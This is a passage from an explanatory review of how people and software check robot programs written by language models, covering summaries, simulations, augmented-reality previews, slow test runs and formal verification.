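Editing the steps is less reliable than reading them, because the language model writes a new program from the edited steps. When Liu and colleagues sent the steps back unchanged, the new program gave the same output about 85% of the time. A user who corrects one step therefore has to read all of them again.

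Liu and colleagues compared showing people the translated steps with giving them general advice on writing requests. All 24 participants completed all three tasks, and the two groups needed similar numbers of attempts. People who saw the translated steps better understood what the model could do and felt more confident. The study didn't measure how many faults participants found, and only three of the 24 had little or no programming experience.

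Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave 62 people sets of rules that restricted a robot's movements in a game of capture the flag, and asked them whether the robot was certain to win if it followed the rules. Some sets were written as logical formulas, some as decision trees and some in English translated symbol by symbol from the formulas. Participants preferred the English but were no more accurate with it.

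Participants answered correctly 45% of the time. Half of the rule sets were sound, so someone who approved every set would have scored about 50%. Participants were especially bad at spotting rules that allowed the robot to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have imagined one winning route and stopped looking. A reader of the apple summary might similarly picture the robot finding the apple and look no further. The task was harder than checking a summary of a single program, because each set of rules allowed many routes.

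### Marketing staff who knew there were mistakes

Virk and Liu tested how well people find flaws when the summary is accurate. Their ten participants worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional experience in programming or data science. A language model wrote and ran code for eight analyses of a hypothetical TV company's sales, then described its methods and results in plain language. Virk and Liu checked each description by hand and corrected any that didn't match the code. The participants saw only the descriptions.

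A highlighted note on each task warned participants that the AI often made mistakes and that some might be hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words before listing its shortcomings, and the three who did best received $6 on top of their $8 fee.

Even so, the group didn't find any flaw consistently. Only one person noticed many of the flaws, and all ten missed some that could lead to a bad business decision. Lack of technical knowledge was only part of the reason. For example, one task asked how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, and five of the ten didn't notice that the AI had tested only $1,000.

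Omissions were the hardest to find. The AI's analysis of what caused sudden peaks in sales left out holidays, and most participants missed this even though seasonal sales are part of their work. In another task, nobody pointed out the factors the AI should have added to its data.

The survey can't show how often these readers would reject a sound analysis, because every analysis in it had at least one flaw. Some of the readers' criticisms were mistaken, so false alarms would be likely.

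Virk and Liu then ran a second survey with 18 people and new descriptions divided into separate steps. For half of the tasks, each participant also saw two alternatives to every step, such as a different way of measuring error. With the steps alone, eight of nine people noticed the flaw in the price analysis, compared with five of ten in the first survey. The groups are so small that chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. The steps did not substantially change how many people noticed any of the other flaws.

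The alternatives had mixed effects. Only four of the nine people who saw them noticed the price flaw, and Virk and Liu suspect the technical detail was overwhelming. On four other tasks, people who saw alternatives found by far the most flaws, though not the flaws the alternatives pointed to. The extra text may have made them think harder.

People might do better with robot summaries, since a cup moving into a box is easier to picture than a statistical model, and Virk and Liu's participants were reading about a company they didn't know. But researchers won't have corrected real summaries by hand, and few reviewers earn a bonus for finding faults. Also, the survey's flaws were in the method that the descriptions covered, whereas a robot's elbow can hit a shelf even if every sentence in the summary is true.

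In ordinary use, some people won't read the summary. In *Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots* (2024), four participants with access to a display of the robot's plan never opened it, or opened it without scrolling or clicking. Scientists also rarely rely on explanations to check code. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) analysed about 500 accounts of how scientists had checked AI-written code. They had run the code in 53% of the accounts, read it in 19%, and asked the AI to explain it in only 3%. Running code first is a sensible way to check an analysis of a data file, but not a program that moves a robot arm.

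### Can a summary make the check worse?

A fluent explanation may persuade people to accept a faulty program. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied how 308 people used a model that answered factual questions. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, right or wrong. When an explanation contradicted itself, people relied less on wrong answers. ChatGPT's three conflicting accounts of the robot's speed could therefore have served as a warning, which a designer would have lost by having a second model tidy up the text.

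Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high-school graduates science and mathematics problems too hard for most of them to solve, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Each group had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers. The table converts the published results into hit rates and false alarm rates.

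| What people saw with the answer | Wrong answers rejected (hit rate) | Right answers rejected (false alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 39% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 42% | 25% |
| The model's full reasoning | 45% | 24% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 48% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 53% | 32% |

The one-sided argument mainly stopped people from rejecting right answers. It also seems to have made them accept a few more wrong ones, but each hit rate is based on only about 100 judgements, so a gap of five points could be due to chance. Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations increase "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But by that measure, people did worst with no explanation (47%, compared with 44% for the one-sided argument). The hit rate deserves more weight for a robot, because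 approving a dangerous program usually does more harm than rejecting a safe one.

Arguments for and against gave the highest hit rate, and a summary of a robot program could use the same format. For the apple loop, the argument in favour would be that the robot moves in the right direction and looks for the right object. The argument against would be that the robot never stops if there is no apple.

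Incomplete explanations may be more harmful than wrong ones. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues had each programmer judge some assertions with a plain-language description and some without. The descriptions did not improve their judgments overall, even when exact. When a description left out one of the assertion's conditions, programmers judged 54% of the assertions correctly, compared with 63% when they had no description. That difference could be due to chance, but they did significantly worse than with exact descriptions and were significantly more confident than with none. The programmers also had the code, so they could have noticed the missing condition, but a non-programmer with only the summary could not.

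### What the user knows that a programmer doesn't

The best argument for summaries is that users know their own task and workplace better than anyone else. A programmer could check every line of the apple program without knowing that the white box is for spoiled fruit. Someone who works there would notice the problem on reading "white box" in the summary. Even a vague summary is often good enough for this check, as long as it names the objects and places.

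Virk and Liu's results partly support the argument. Their participants found a variety of real flaws, a third of which involved marketing knowledge. But most of them didn't think of holidays when they read about an unfamiliar statistical method, even though they knew about holidays. Users may do better when the description stays close to things they handle every day. Palod and colleagues found that explanations giving reasoning or a summary of it helped most when people knew the subject, while explanations giving arguments for and against helped most when people doubted that they could solve the problem. A cook checking a kitchen robot knows the subject when the summary is about eggs, but not when it is about joint speeds.

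A summary therefore has to connect the program to what the user knows. A user who knows there is a staircase 1 metre to the robot's right has more reason to think of it after reading "the program sets no limit on distance" than after reading "moves right until it finds the apple".

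## Is watching a simulated run or an augmented-reality preview better than reading?

Watching a virtual robot can reveal a fault that isn't in any summary, such as an elbow swinging into a shelf, because the run shows motion that the program's text leaves out. But each run shows only one course of events in one version of the room, so reading is still better for finding a fault that depends on a condition nobody thought to set up, such as a room with no apple in it.

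The experiments on watching mostly fit this division, but they don't test it directly, because none of them compared a group that read a program's code with a group that watched a simulation of the same program.

### How to build a simulated dry run

A simulated dry run takes four steps:

1. Someone makes a scene model, which records the shape and position of each object around the robot.
2. They add a robot model, a file that describes the arm's segments, how the joints connect them and how far each joint can turn.
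3. A physics engine, software that imitates gravity and collisions, repeatedly calculates where everything will be a fraction of a second later.
4. The generated program runs as usual, but its commands go to the virtual arm. The reviewer watches, and can usually pause the run or play it again.

Modelling the robot's surroundings is often the slow part of simulating a run. *Online and Offline Robot Programming via Augmented Reality Workspaces* (Thoo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021) lists this step among the main drawbacks of simulators, because it takes time and the model has to be accurate.

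*PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) automated this step. The system starts from a map that the robot makes with its own camera, which contains a description, some pictures and a cloud of surface points for every object. For each object, it either picks a similar 3D shape from a large database or generates a new one from the pictures, then fits the shape to the points. A language model labels the object with the actions that apply to it, such as opening or slicing. Building a scene of about 30 objects took about five minutes with the database and about an hour with generated shapes.

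The copies are imperfect. In one scene, the database method replaced a van with a pickup truck, so a virtual arm could pass over the back of the truck, where the real van has a roof. Generated shapes usually looked more like the real objects, but some had holes. Some actions also have no visible effect. When the robot slices an onion, the system records that the onion is sliced, but the onion on the screen stays whole.

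A simulation built from the robot's own camera can also hide the camera's mistakes. If the camera misses a glass door, the door will be missing from the simulation too, and the virtual arm will pass through the space the real door occupies. The reviewer sees no collision because the program and the test rely on the same faulty map. Comparing the virtual scene with the real room before the run would catch many such omissions and requires no programming knowledge.

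### The apple loop with and without an apple

Liang and colleagues' apple loop moves a robot right at 0.1 metres a second until it detects an apple, with no limit on time or distance. The table shows what a reviewer would see in four simulated scenes, assuming the robot stops when the loop ends.

| Simulated scene | What the virtual robot does | What the real robot could do |
|---|---|---|
| An apple comes into view after 1 metre | Stops after 10 seconds | The same, if the room matches |
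| There is no apple | Keeps going until it hits something or the reviewer ends the run | The same |
| An apple comes into view after 1 metre, but the scene model lacks a staircase half a metre away | Stops after 10 seconds | Falls down the stairs |
| The simulated camera detects an apple that the real camera won't recognise | Stops after 10 seconds | Keeps going |

A simulated run reveals the loop's missing limit only if the scene has no apple. A reviewer who builds the scene from the user's request will put an apple in it, so the loop will look safe however many times they run it. Moving the apple or changing its colour won't reveal the problem either, as long as the simulated camera can still detect it.

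The simulated function library can also hide a fault. If velocity commands expire in the simulated library but not in the real one, the virtual robot stops at the apple and the real robot drives into it.

Reading the program can help a reviewer choose which scenes to test. Someone who notices the `while` in the apple loop can ask for a run in which its condition never changes. For each condition in the program, including those that control loops, a reviewer can ask for at least one run in which it is true and one in which it is false. If the program tries again when an apple slips out of the gripper, the apple has to slip in one of the runs.

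Even a good set of scenes leaves out some variation. Ikeda and Szafir point out in *Advancing the Design of Visual Debugging Tools for Roboticists* that the same program can give different results on the same robot because of communication delays, hardware errors or unstable surroundings. A simulator that doesn't model these disturbances may show the same run every time.

### A gripper that never drops anything

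Contact between objects is hard to simulate, so some simulators fake it. *Robot Plan Visualization using Hololens2*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology by Gad (2024), describes a trial version that did this. When the virtual gripper closed on a virtual cube, the software switched off gravity for the cube and attached it to one of the fingers. The cube then followed the gripper, although parts of the gripper visibly passed through it.

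A simulation like this can show where the robot takes the cube but not whether a real gripper would hold it. The virtual gripper would hold a wet glass or a soft shirt as firmly as the cube. This gap is serious because most of the failures that Hu and colleagues analysed came from mistakes about the grip or the object itself.

A simulator that calculates friction predicts a grip better than one that just attaches the object to the gripper, but someone still has to enter the object's weight and how slippery it is. The video may look much the same with both, so a reviewer should find out which kind of simulator produced it.

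### What 93 people predicted with PerceptTwin

Gauthier and colleagues tested whether a simulated run helps people predict if a robot's plan will succeed. Their 93 participants saw a picture of each scene and a video of either the robot's scan from several angles or PerceptTwin's simulation of the plan.

Three of the five questions were about plans that failed partway because the robot couldn't carry out a step:

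- A one-armed robot tried to open a fridge while holding a mug.
- A one-armed robot tried to pick up several blocks before putting any down.
- A robot tried to put a traffic cone on top of a dumpster that was too high for it.

Accuracy on this kind of question was up to 18% higher on average with the simulation, a statistically significant improvement. The other two questions were about plans that ran to the end, one with the right result and one with the wrong result. Accuracy on these questions also rose, but not significantly.

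The improvement on the three plans that failed partway may not have come from watching the robot. The simulator could display an error message when a step was impossible, so participants could have predicted failure just from reading that the robot's hand wasn't free. A participant who predicted failure every time would also have got all three right. Only one of the five plans was sound, which is too few to show whether simulation leads people to reject sound plans.

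A plan that runs to the end but does the wrong thing is harder to catch, because no error message appears and the viewer has to compare the final scene with the request. Two questions are too few to measure how much simulation helps with this.

The fridge example does suggest one advantage of watching. Gauthier and colleagues suspect that people read "pick up" as something a person with two hands would do, even though they knew the robot had one arm. Most people can hold a mug and open a fridge at the same time, so the plan sounds sensible. A simulation shows people what the robot can actually do, so they don't have to imagine it.

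A run can also reach the right result in a dangerous way. In a separate test without human viewers, robots had to slice vegetables in a scene that included a person. A language model that checked the results flagged that the knife was within about 0.75 metres of the person. Someone watching the vegetables could easily miss this, since the robot was doing what the user had asked.

### Sound-looking programs that failed in a factory simulation

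A detailed simulation of a real controller can reveal faults that are almost impossible to see in the code. In *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) connected a language model to ABB's RobotStudio, which simulates a factory cell and its robot's controller. The model wrote a program, RobotStudio ran it, and the model used the results to correct any failures.

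One program told the robot to pick up boxes with a suction cup and release them on a pallet. The release height was right for an orange box 100 millimetres tall, with 40 millimetres to spare. The program used the same height for a green box 200 millimetres tall, which put the tip of the tool 60 millimetres below the top of the box:

100 + 40 − 200 = −60.

The program was valid and the robot could reach every position, but the simulated suction cup did not release the box. The correct clearance, measured from the top of an orange box, was 140 millimetres, not 40.

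A real box might have behaved differently. If the cup holds the box by its top, the bottom of the box reaches the pallet when the cup is still 60 millimetres above the programmed height. A real arm would then press the box into the pallet or stop with an error. The simulation correctly rejected the program, but someone who saw only a box stuck to a suction cup might not realise that the real robot could crush the box.

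Zhou and colleagues then had the model write programs that stacked 14 boxes in a pyramid. The program for the orange boxes worked the first time. The first two attempts for the green boxes, which went on a different pallet, failed because the robot couldn't reach some positions.

The third attempt placed six boxes correctly before a wrist joint went out of range. The program kept returning the arm to a stored rest position in which that joint was already turned about 112 degrees, and a later movement pushed it too far. The successful version first moved the arm to a position with the joint near zero, then let the controller choose an easier way back to rest. A reviewer who approved the program after watching the robot place five boxes would have missed the fault, even though the remaining boxes seemed to need only the same movements.

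These failures are good evidence that simulation can expose faults that checks on the text miss. They are weaker evidence about whether people would notice such faults by watching, because software detected the failures from the controller's errors, the suction signal and the positions of the boxes. People started the tasks, chose when to run corrections and confirmed the final results.

Much of the success also depended on preparation. Engineers had already built the virtual cell, its tools and its signals, and the software could look up the exact size of each box. Zhou and colleagues tested one cell and reported the results as individual cases. They still expect experts to prepare each cell and supervise the outcome.

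### How a virtual arm finds its place in a real room

Augmented reality avoids much of the work of building a scene, because the reviewer sees the real shelf and only the robot has to be virtual. But the virtual robot has to appear in exactly the right place. Thoo and colleagues describe one way to do this with a phone or tablet:

1. Someone puts a printed picture near the robot and records its position and angle relative to the robot's base.
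2. The device's camera recognises the picture, and software calculates where the picture is relative to the device.
3. The software combines the two measurements to work out where the robot's base is, and draws the virtual robot there.

In mathematical terms, each measurement is a transformation, which combines a shift and a rotation. If T(a→b) is the transformation that gives the place of b as seen from a, then

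T(device→base) = T(device→picture) × T(picture→base).

An error in either measurement moves the whole virtual arm. If the angle is wrong by one degree, a point 1 metre away moves by about 17 millimetres. A gripper whose real path overlaps a shelf by 1 centimetre could then appear to miss it.

Other systems rely on a person to align the virtual robot with the real one. In *Robot Programming with Augmented Reality* (Leins, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), someone manually sets a reference point at the base of the real robot. The headset also continuously receives the real robot's joint angles, so the graphics can follow its movements. This suggests that a reviewer can check any preview by walking around the robot before the virtual arm moves, to see whether the virtual arm exactly covers the real one.

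Good alignment still leaves problems with depth. *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2017) used a HoloLens, a headset with a see-through display. The headset did not hide virtual objects that were behind real ones, so a virtual arm behind a real box could look as if it were in front.

A virtual arm also can't move real objects. In Gad's preview, the real cubes stayed on the table while the virtual robot simulated stacking them, and coloured slabs marked where the cubes would have gone. This works for two cubes, but in a longer task the reviewer has to remember which objects the robot would already have moved, because the real ones are still in their original places.

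An augmented-reality preview can reveal that an object has moved since someone wrote the program. Yigitbas, Jovanovikj and Engels (2021), in *Simplifying Robot Programming using Augmented Reality and End-User Development*, give the example of an object a few centimetres from where it was. A simulation using the old scene model would show a successful grasp, but a reviewer wearing a headset could see the virtual gripper miss the real object. The paper's system shows a simulated robot in the real workspace. The researchers evaluated it by interviewing experts, so it is unclear how many such errors users would notice.

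### Approving points without seeing the path

A preview can also leave out an important part of the motion. Fang, Zieliński and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Waypoint Generation for Collaborative Robots using LLMs and Mixed Reality*, built a system in which a user asks aloud for a task, such as moving objects between two stools. A language model writes code that generates waypoints, the positions the gripper should pass through. The user sees them as red spheres in a headset and approves them before the robot moves.

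The robot's own controller then plans the movement between the waypoints, so the user has approved where the gripper will go but hasn't seen how the elbow will move on the way. The system also doesn't detect singularities, which are positions, such as an almost straight arm, where the elbow has to turn very fast. And it assumes that objects haven't moved since someone scanned the room.

A preview that shows the whole arm throughout the movement would solve part of this problem, provided it uses the same path as the real controller. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes how experienced operators of humanoid robots play the planned motion as a transparent robot and look for collisions and bad joint positions. During the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition in which a fall could end a team's chances, operators used previews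 to inspect motions before the real robot made them.

### Do people spot more collisions with a headset?

Few studies of previews have measured how well people judge a robot's motion. Rosen and colleagues did so by asking 32 people whether an arm would hit blocks on a tabletop. Each person judged the same 14 motions in three ways. The table includes d′, a measure of how well people tell colliding motions from safe ones. It is zero for someone who can't tell them apart.

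| What participants saw | Motions judged correctly | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| A virtual arm over the real blocks, in a headset | 76% | 1.79 |
| A virtual arm and a 3D scan of the blocks, on a monitor | 66% | 0.94 |
| The real arm moving, with a button to stop it | 60% | 0.82 |

The formula is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A d′ of 1.79 could mean, for example, that someone catches 81% of the collisions and wrongly flags 19% of the safe motions.

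The headset was significantly better than both the monitor and watching the real arm. It was also faster than the monitor, taking about 12 seconds per motion compared with 19. The monitor was not significantly better than watching the real arm.

Some of the headset's advantage may come from a better view of the scene rather than from the display itself. Headset users looked at the real blocks, whereas monitor users saw a scan from a single depth camera and had to change their viewpoint with a mouse and keyboard. A monitor with an accurate scene model might do better. The comparison with the real arm is less fair because everyone did that part first and may have improved with practice by the later parts.

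For a rough comparison with reading, the hit rate and false alarm rate of Kaufman and Murali's programmers give a d′ of about 0.6. This shows that the headset result is strong by the standards of human review, but it doesn't prove that watching is better, because judging an assertion is very different from judging a moving arm. The headset participants still misjudged about a quarter of the motions, although they knew that the only possible fault was a collision with the blocks.

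People rated watching the real arm as the most usable of the three methods, slightly ahead of the headset, although they gave the fewest correct answers with it. They were right that the headset helped them most, but a designer who relied on usability ratings alone might have concluded that no preview was needed.

### Four people and 97%

Gad reports a much higher figure. Participants identified failures 97% of the time when they watched a virtual robot stack two cubes. They could also read a description of each action and replay it. The failures included a gripper that didn't close, a cube dropped too early and a plan with a missing grasp.

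The figure comes from only four people, each of whom saw seven failures and three successful runs. That makes 28 chances to catch a failure, so one miss changes the result by more than three percentage points. The study had no group without the preview. Participants had seen a successful run beforehand and knew that they were looking for failures. Most of the failures were obvious by the end, such as a cube in the wrong place.

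In the hardest case, the robot stacked the blue cube on the red one instead of the red on the blue, and the result looked like a success. Participants could find the mistake by replaying the actions and comparing them with the written plan. This suggests that a preview should come with a description of what the robot is supposed to do, because people can miss a wrong order when the movement is smooth. All the failures were errors in doing the task, so the thesis doesn't show whether people would notice a danger such as a hand in the robot's path.

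### What newer experiments found

Two larger experiments from 2026 gave weaker support for augmented reality, although neither tested whether people find faults in programs. Leins and colleagues had 71 people program a real robot arm, either with a headset or with a teach pendant, the handheld control panel that comes with the robot. Average usability scores were 82.6 for the headset and 79.3 for the pendant, which was not a significant difference. The headset also did not significantly reduce mental effort.

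The headset may still help people who find it hard to picture objects turning in space. People who did worse on a test of this ability found the pendant harder to use. With the headset, that relationship was weaker and not significant. This result is exploratory but plausible, because without the headset people have to imagine the robot's path from numbers on a screen.

In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026), Qu, Fronk and colleagues studied what people notice when working near a moving robot. Thirty people walked through a cluttered room while a four-legged robot explored it. Half saw the robot's position and planned path in a headset, and half saw the same information on a phone. The researchers interrupted the task at several points to ask what was happening.

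At the first interruption, 13 of the 15 headset users knew where the robot was, compared with 7 of the 15 phone users. But across the experiment, headset users were no better at predicting what the robot would do next, even though the headset showed its planned path on the floor. They were also no better at noticing hazards, such as a toy car crossing the room or an obstacle at head height. Both groups rated their system highly for usability.

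Eye tracking suggests why. Headset users spent much less time looking at a map, but spent the saved time looking at the virtual graphics. Both groups looked at the physical room about 30% of the time. A reviewer who follows a virtual arm could similarly overlook the real shelf next to it. However, Qu and colleagues' participants were busy with another task. Someone who can replay a preview and watch only the shelf may do better.

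### A slow first run on the real robot

A slow run on the real robot does not need a scene model. The objects have their true weight, the camera is the one the program will use, and the real library determines whether a velocity command expires. A slow run can reveal that the gripper drops a shirt, which a simulation that assumes a perfect grip cannot.

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, supports such runs with rules on speed. IBF Solutions' summary of part 2 of the 2025 edition lists reduced speed as a mandatory safety function, with a limit of 250 millimetres a second, the same figure that OSHA cited in 1987. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, part 1 has requirements for automatic operation and for manual operation at both reduced and high speed. The switch between modes should lock in each position so that nobody changes the mode by accident.

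The standard's safety requirements also cover the program. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, a "robot application" includes the task program as well as the gripper, the intended use and the workpieces. A newly generated program therefore changes the application even if the robot and its fence stay the same.

A speed limit reduces the harm a faulty program can do during a test, but it doesn't determine which branches to run or what counts as a pass. A factory has to get the procedure for a particular robot from the manufacturer's instructions. In part 1, ISO (2025) lists commissioning and programming among the subjects of the instruction handbook.

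The person watching a slow run also has to stop the robot in time. An arm moving at 250 millimetres a second travels 25 centimetres if the watcher takes one second to react, and further before it stops. The closest measurement of this skill comes from Rosen and colleagues' test with the real arm and a stop button, where people judged only 60% of the motions correctly. A slow run is therefore a poor way to find a collision that a preview could have shown with nobody in the arm's reach.

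Some faults also don't show up at low speed. If a robot follows the same path at a quarter of its normal speed, its accelerations fall to a sixteenth, because acceleration depends on the square of the speed. A suction cup that holds a box during the slow run may drop it at full speed, and a glass of water that didn't spill in the test may spill in use.

Slowing the robot can change where it stops. The more careful version of the apple loop stops after 20 seconds, when the robot has moved about 2 metres. If a technician slows the robot to a quarter of its speed without slowing the program's clock, the robot moves only half a metre in that time. If a staircase is 1 metre away and no apple is in sight, the robot stops short of the stairs in the slowed test but reaches them on its first run at normal speed.

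## Can software find the faults and leave people the decision?

Software can stop some dangerous motions even if nobody reads the program, and it can find faults that people often miss in the code or the motion. But most automatic checks catch only what somebody has written a rule against. People still have to choose the rules and judge whatever the rules don't cover.

| Check | What it examines | Faults it can catch | What can get past it |
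|---|---|---|---|
| Limits in the function library | Each command, when the program sends it | Excessive speed; motion that goes on too long | A slow move to the wrong place |
| Analysis of the code | The program's text | An undefined name; a value out of range; a loop with no time limit | An elbow that hits a shelf |
| Formal check | Every sequence of events the program allows | Steps in the wrong order; a stove left on | Anything the rules don't mention |
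| Analysis of the execution trace | The motion in one run | A fast joint; a collision; a pinch point | A branch that the run didn't reach |

### Making the apple loop safe without a reviewer

Liang and colleagues' apple loop has no time limit and no stop command at the end. The developers of the function library can deal with both faults by writing `set_velocity` more carefully, here in outline:

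```
def set_velocity(x, y, z):
    if locked or seconds_moving() > 20:
        stop_and_lock()
        raise TimeLimitError
    send_to_motors(cap(x), cap(y), cap(z), expires_after=0.3)
```

The last line caps the speed and makes every command expire after 0.3 seconds. When the camera detects the apple, the loop ends and the command is no longer renewed, so the robot starts to brake within 3 centimetres. The expiry has to run on the robot's controller, separately from the generated program, so that the robot also stops if the camera software hangs.

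If there is no apple, the loop keeps renewing the command, so the command never expires. The function's time-out stops the robot after 20 seconds or 2 metres of motion and locks it until a person resets it. Without the lock, a generated program could ignore the error and carry on.

These limits protect people from every program that uses the function, but they are crude. A twenty-second limit is too long near a staircase and far too short for a robot that fetches parts across a warehouse, so someone who knows the site has to set the numbers.

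A cap can also hide a fault. The software in *Act-Observe-Rewrite* reduces any requested shift above 2 to exactly 2, and the program continues. If the program requested 5, its later steps then run from a position they weren't written for. Refusing the command with an error would interrupt the work but make the fault obvious.

### Finding faults in the text

Software can analyse a program without running it. It turns the text into a tree of loops, conditions and calls, then searches the tree for suspicious patterns. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) describes 29 such checks for control programs written by language models. Some resemble Google's 2022 filter for forbidden commands. Others look for values outside a permitted range, possible divisions by zero, and paths through the program that end without returning a command.

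A similar rule would catch the apple loop by flagging every `while` loop that moves the robot and has no clock or counter in its condition. No software can work out for every program whether its loops will end, but a checker can easily require a visible time limit. The rule would also flag some sound programs, such as those that rely on a time-out in the library.

Passing this kind of analysis means little if the rules are narrow. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that the analysis tools flagged only about 5% of one collection of insecure programs. It also reports that language models tended to overcorrect in response to warnings, removing behaviour that the task required. A model warned about contact might similarly write a program in which the robot never touches the tray it is supposed to wipe.

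### Checking the program against the room

Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs*, combine analysis of the text with checks during the run. In their system, VeBot, the model writes in a small language with commands such as `forward 3` and `grasp "bottle"`. Before the robot moves, software looks for three kinds of error:

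- malformed words and numbers, such as `123.23.45`
- incomplete commands, such as a `goto` that gives a place but not the direction the robot should face
- commands that make no sense in context, such as a distance out of range, or a `goto` before the program has started the robot's mapping software.

The software reports each error with its line number and cause, and the model corrects the program.

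VeBot then checks the commands in order against the robot's current map. A `forward` command needs enough free space ahead, and a `grasp` command needs an object within the arm's reach. If a destination is in a part of the house the robot hasn't seen, VeBot sends the robot to the nearest reachable point on the known map, updates the map and continues checking.

VeBot can catch a blocked doorway that nobody could have found in the code. But it checks the later commands while the robot is moving, and the model may rewrite them then, so the robot may run changes that the person who approved the original program hasn't approved.

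On 35 simulated household tasks, VeBot succeeded more than 88% of the time with each of five language models. Three other methods, including the one by Liang and colleagues, stayed below 60%. On 15 tasks with a real robot, VeBot succeeded 80% to 93% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 20% to 53% for the other methods.

However, Nie and colleagues counted a task as successful if the program ran without errors or failures after at most five rounds of correction. Seven of the simulated tasks were vague requests such as "I am thirsty", and by that definition a robot that fetched an empty cup could count as successful. The comparison also doesn't show how much the checks contributed, because the models wrote VeBot's programs in the simpler language and the other programs in Python.

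### Proving that the stove goes off

A formal check tests a program against a rule written in logic. The omelette program, which ends with the stove on, would break this one:

G(stove on → F stove off)

G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if so, then", and F means "now or at some later moment". So the rule requires that whenever the stove is on, it is eventually turned off. A model checker is software that represents the program as a set of states and examines every sequence of states the program allows.

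For the apple loop, the rule could be G(moving → F stopped), which means that whenever the robot is moving, it must eventually stop. The camera may or may not detect an apple on each pass, so the model checker includes the case where it never detects one and the robot never stops. The check finds this fault without anyone thinking to remove the apple, as they would have to in a simulation, but someone still has to think of the rule. The rule sets no deadline, so a robot that moves for three days before stopping satisfies it.

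Developers can run formal checks at different times. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey, describes SafeGate, which rejects unsafe requests before a model writes any code, and Safety Chip, which checks each action just before the robot takes it. The survey also describes a method for proving, under stated assumptions, that a combination of verified programs obeys the safety rules. This would help with actions that are harmless separately but dangerous together, like raising a full glass and opening the gripper.

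### Who checks the rules?

Few end users can write logical formulas, so several systems have a language model translate rules from ordinary language. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) notes that many of these systems still need people to review and correct the translations. The reviewer then has to check the rules instead of the program. Checking the rules is no easier if the reviewer has to read them as formulas, since the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study missed about half of the wrong assertions, which are also formal rules.

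Lee, Porfirio and colleagues (2025), in *VeriPlan*, let users check the rules in plain English. Their system deals with plans for people rather than robot code, such as a week's appointments, a dinner for guests with different diets, or the order in which a counsellor escorts quarrelling relatives through a hospital. It works like this:

1. The user describes the task, and GPT-4 writes a plan.
2. GPT-4 also extracts rules from the description, turns them into logic and translates them back into English.
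3. The user confirms or corrects each rule and sets its strictness with a slider.
4. A model checker tests the plan against the rules and reports any that it breaks.
5. GPT-4 revises the plan, with up to three attempts in all.

Twelve people tried the full system and versions with parts removed. They rated the full system significantly higher than GPT-4 alone for performance, usefulness and satisfaction, but Lee and colleagues did not measure whether its plans were better. When using a version that didn't let them confirm the rules, five of the 12 gave up after at most two attempts because they couldn't correct rules that were wrong. These five noticed bad rules, but the study doesn't show how many bad rules the others missed.

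One of the paper's own example rules contains an error. In the English version, a robot should keep cleaning until it finishes or its battery runs out, but the printed formula has a stray "not" in front of "battery dead". Taken literally, the formula requires nothing while the battery works and requires the robot to clean once the battery is dead. Translating the formula back into English could expose the mistake, but a language model might write the intended rule instead of a literal translation.

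When a rule's slider is set below 100%, the system may leave that rule out of a check, and four participants were unsure what the percentages did. One participant set the slider to 70% for a rule that nobody should move through the hospital without an escort, although the task described the rule as a safety protocol. Sliders suit preferences about appointments, but a safety rule shouldn't become optional just because the model can't find a plan that obeys it.

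*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) also uses logic. It checks lists of household actions for steps that are missing, unnecessary or out of order, but without proving anything about the lists. A model turns a request to make tea into a formula that requires the robot to heat the water, add the tea and serve it, in any order, so a robot that served the tea before heating the water would satisfy it. A language model then reads the list a few actions at a time and corrects it, using the formula's terms as hints.

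With Claude as the checker, errors in the order of steps fell from 16.5 to 9.5 per plan. Without the formulas, they fell almost as far, to 9.8. Missing actions fell only from 10.3 to 10.2. These counts are probably too high, because Grigorev and colleagues compared each plan with a single reference plan, position by position, so one extra step at the start could make every later step count as an error. Still, the method did little to reduce omissions, the faults people find hardest to see.

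### Five checks on the motion

Kim and colleagues' RoboCritics examines what the arm does in a simulated run. It has five "critics", each a piece of ordinary software that reads the execution trace and returns OK, a warning or an error:

- **Space usage:** whether the arm takes up more than half of its permitted workspace, or leaves it.
- **Collision:** whether the gripper comes close to an object or overlaps it.
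- **Joint speed:** whether any part of the arm moves too fast.
- **Gripper direction:** whether the gripper moves quickly in the direction its fingers point, which could spear someone.
- **Pinch points:** whether two parts of the arm come close enough together to trap a hand.

The collision critic measures distances from the gripper, so an elbow could hit a shelf without setting it off.

The joint-speed critic takes each pair of consecutive records in the trace and works out how far a point on each segment of the arm has moved. It then divides the distance by the time between the records:

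v = |p(t) − p(t−1)| / Δt

If a point on the forearm moves 6 centimetres in 50 milliseconds, its speed is 0.06/0.05, or 1.2 metres a second. The critic issues a warning above 1 metre a second and an error above the robot's maximum. It would therefore warn about the nearly straight arm, whose elbow swings at about 1.1 metres a second.

Despite its name, the critic measures speed through space, not how fast a joint turns. If a joint makes one full turn a second, a point 10 centimetres from it moves at only 0.63 metres a second, and the critic gives no warning. Speed through space matters more to a bystander, but the critic could miss a motor exceeding its limit.

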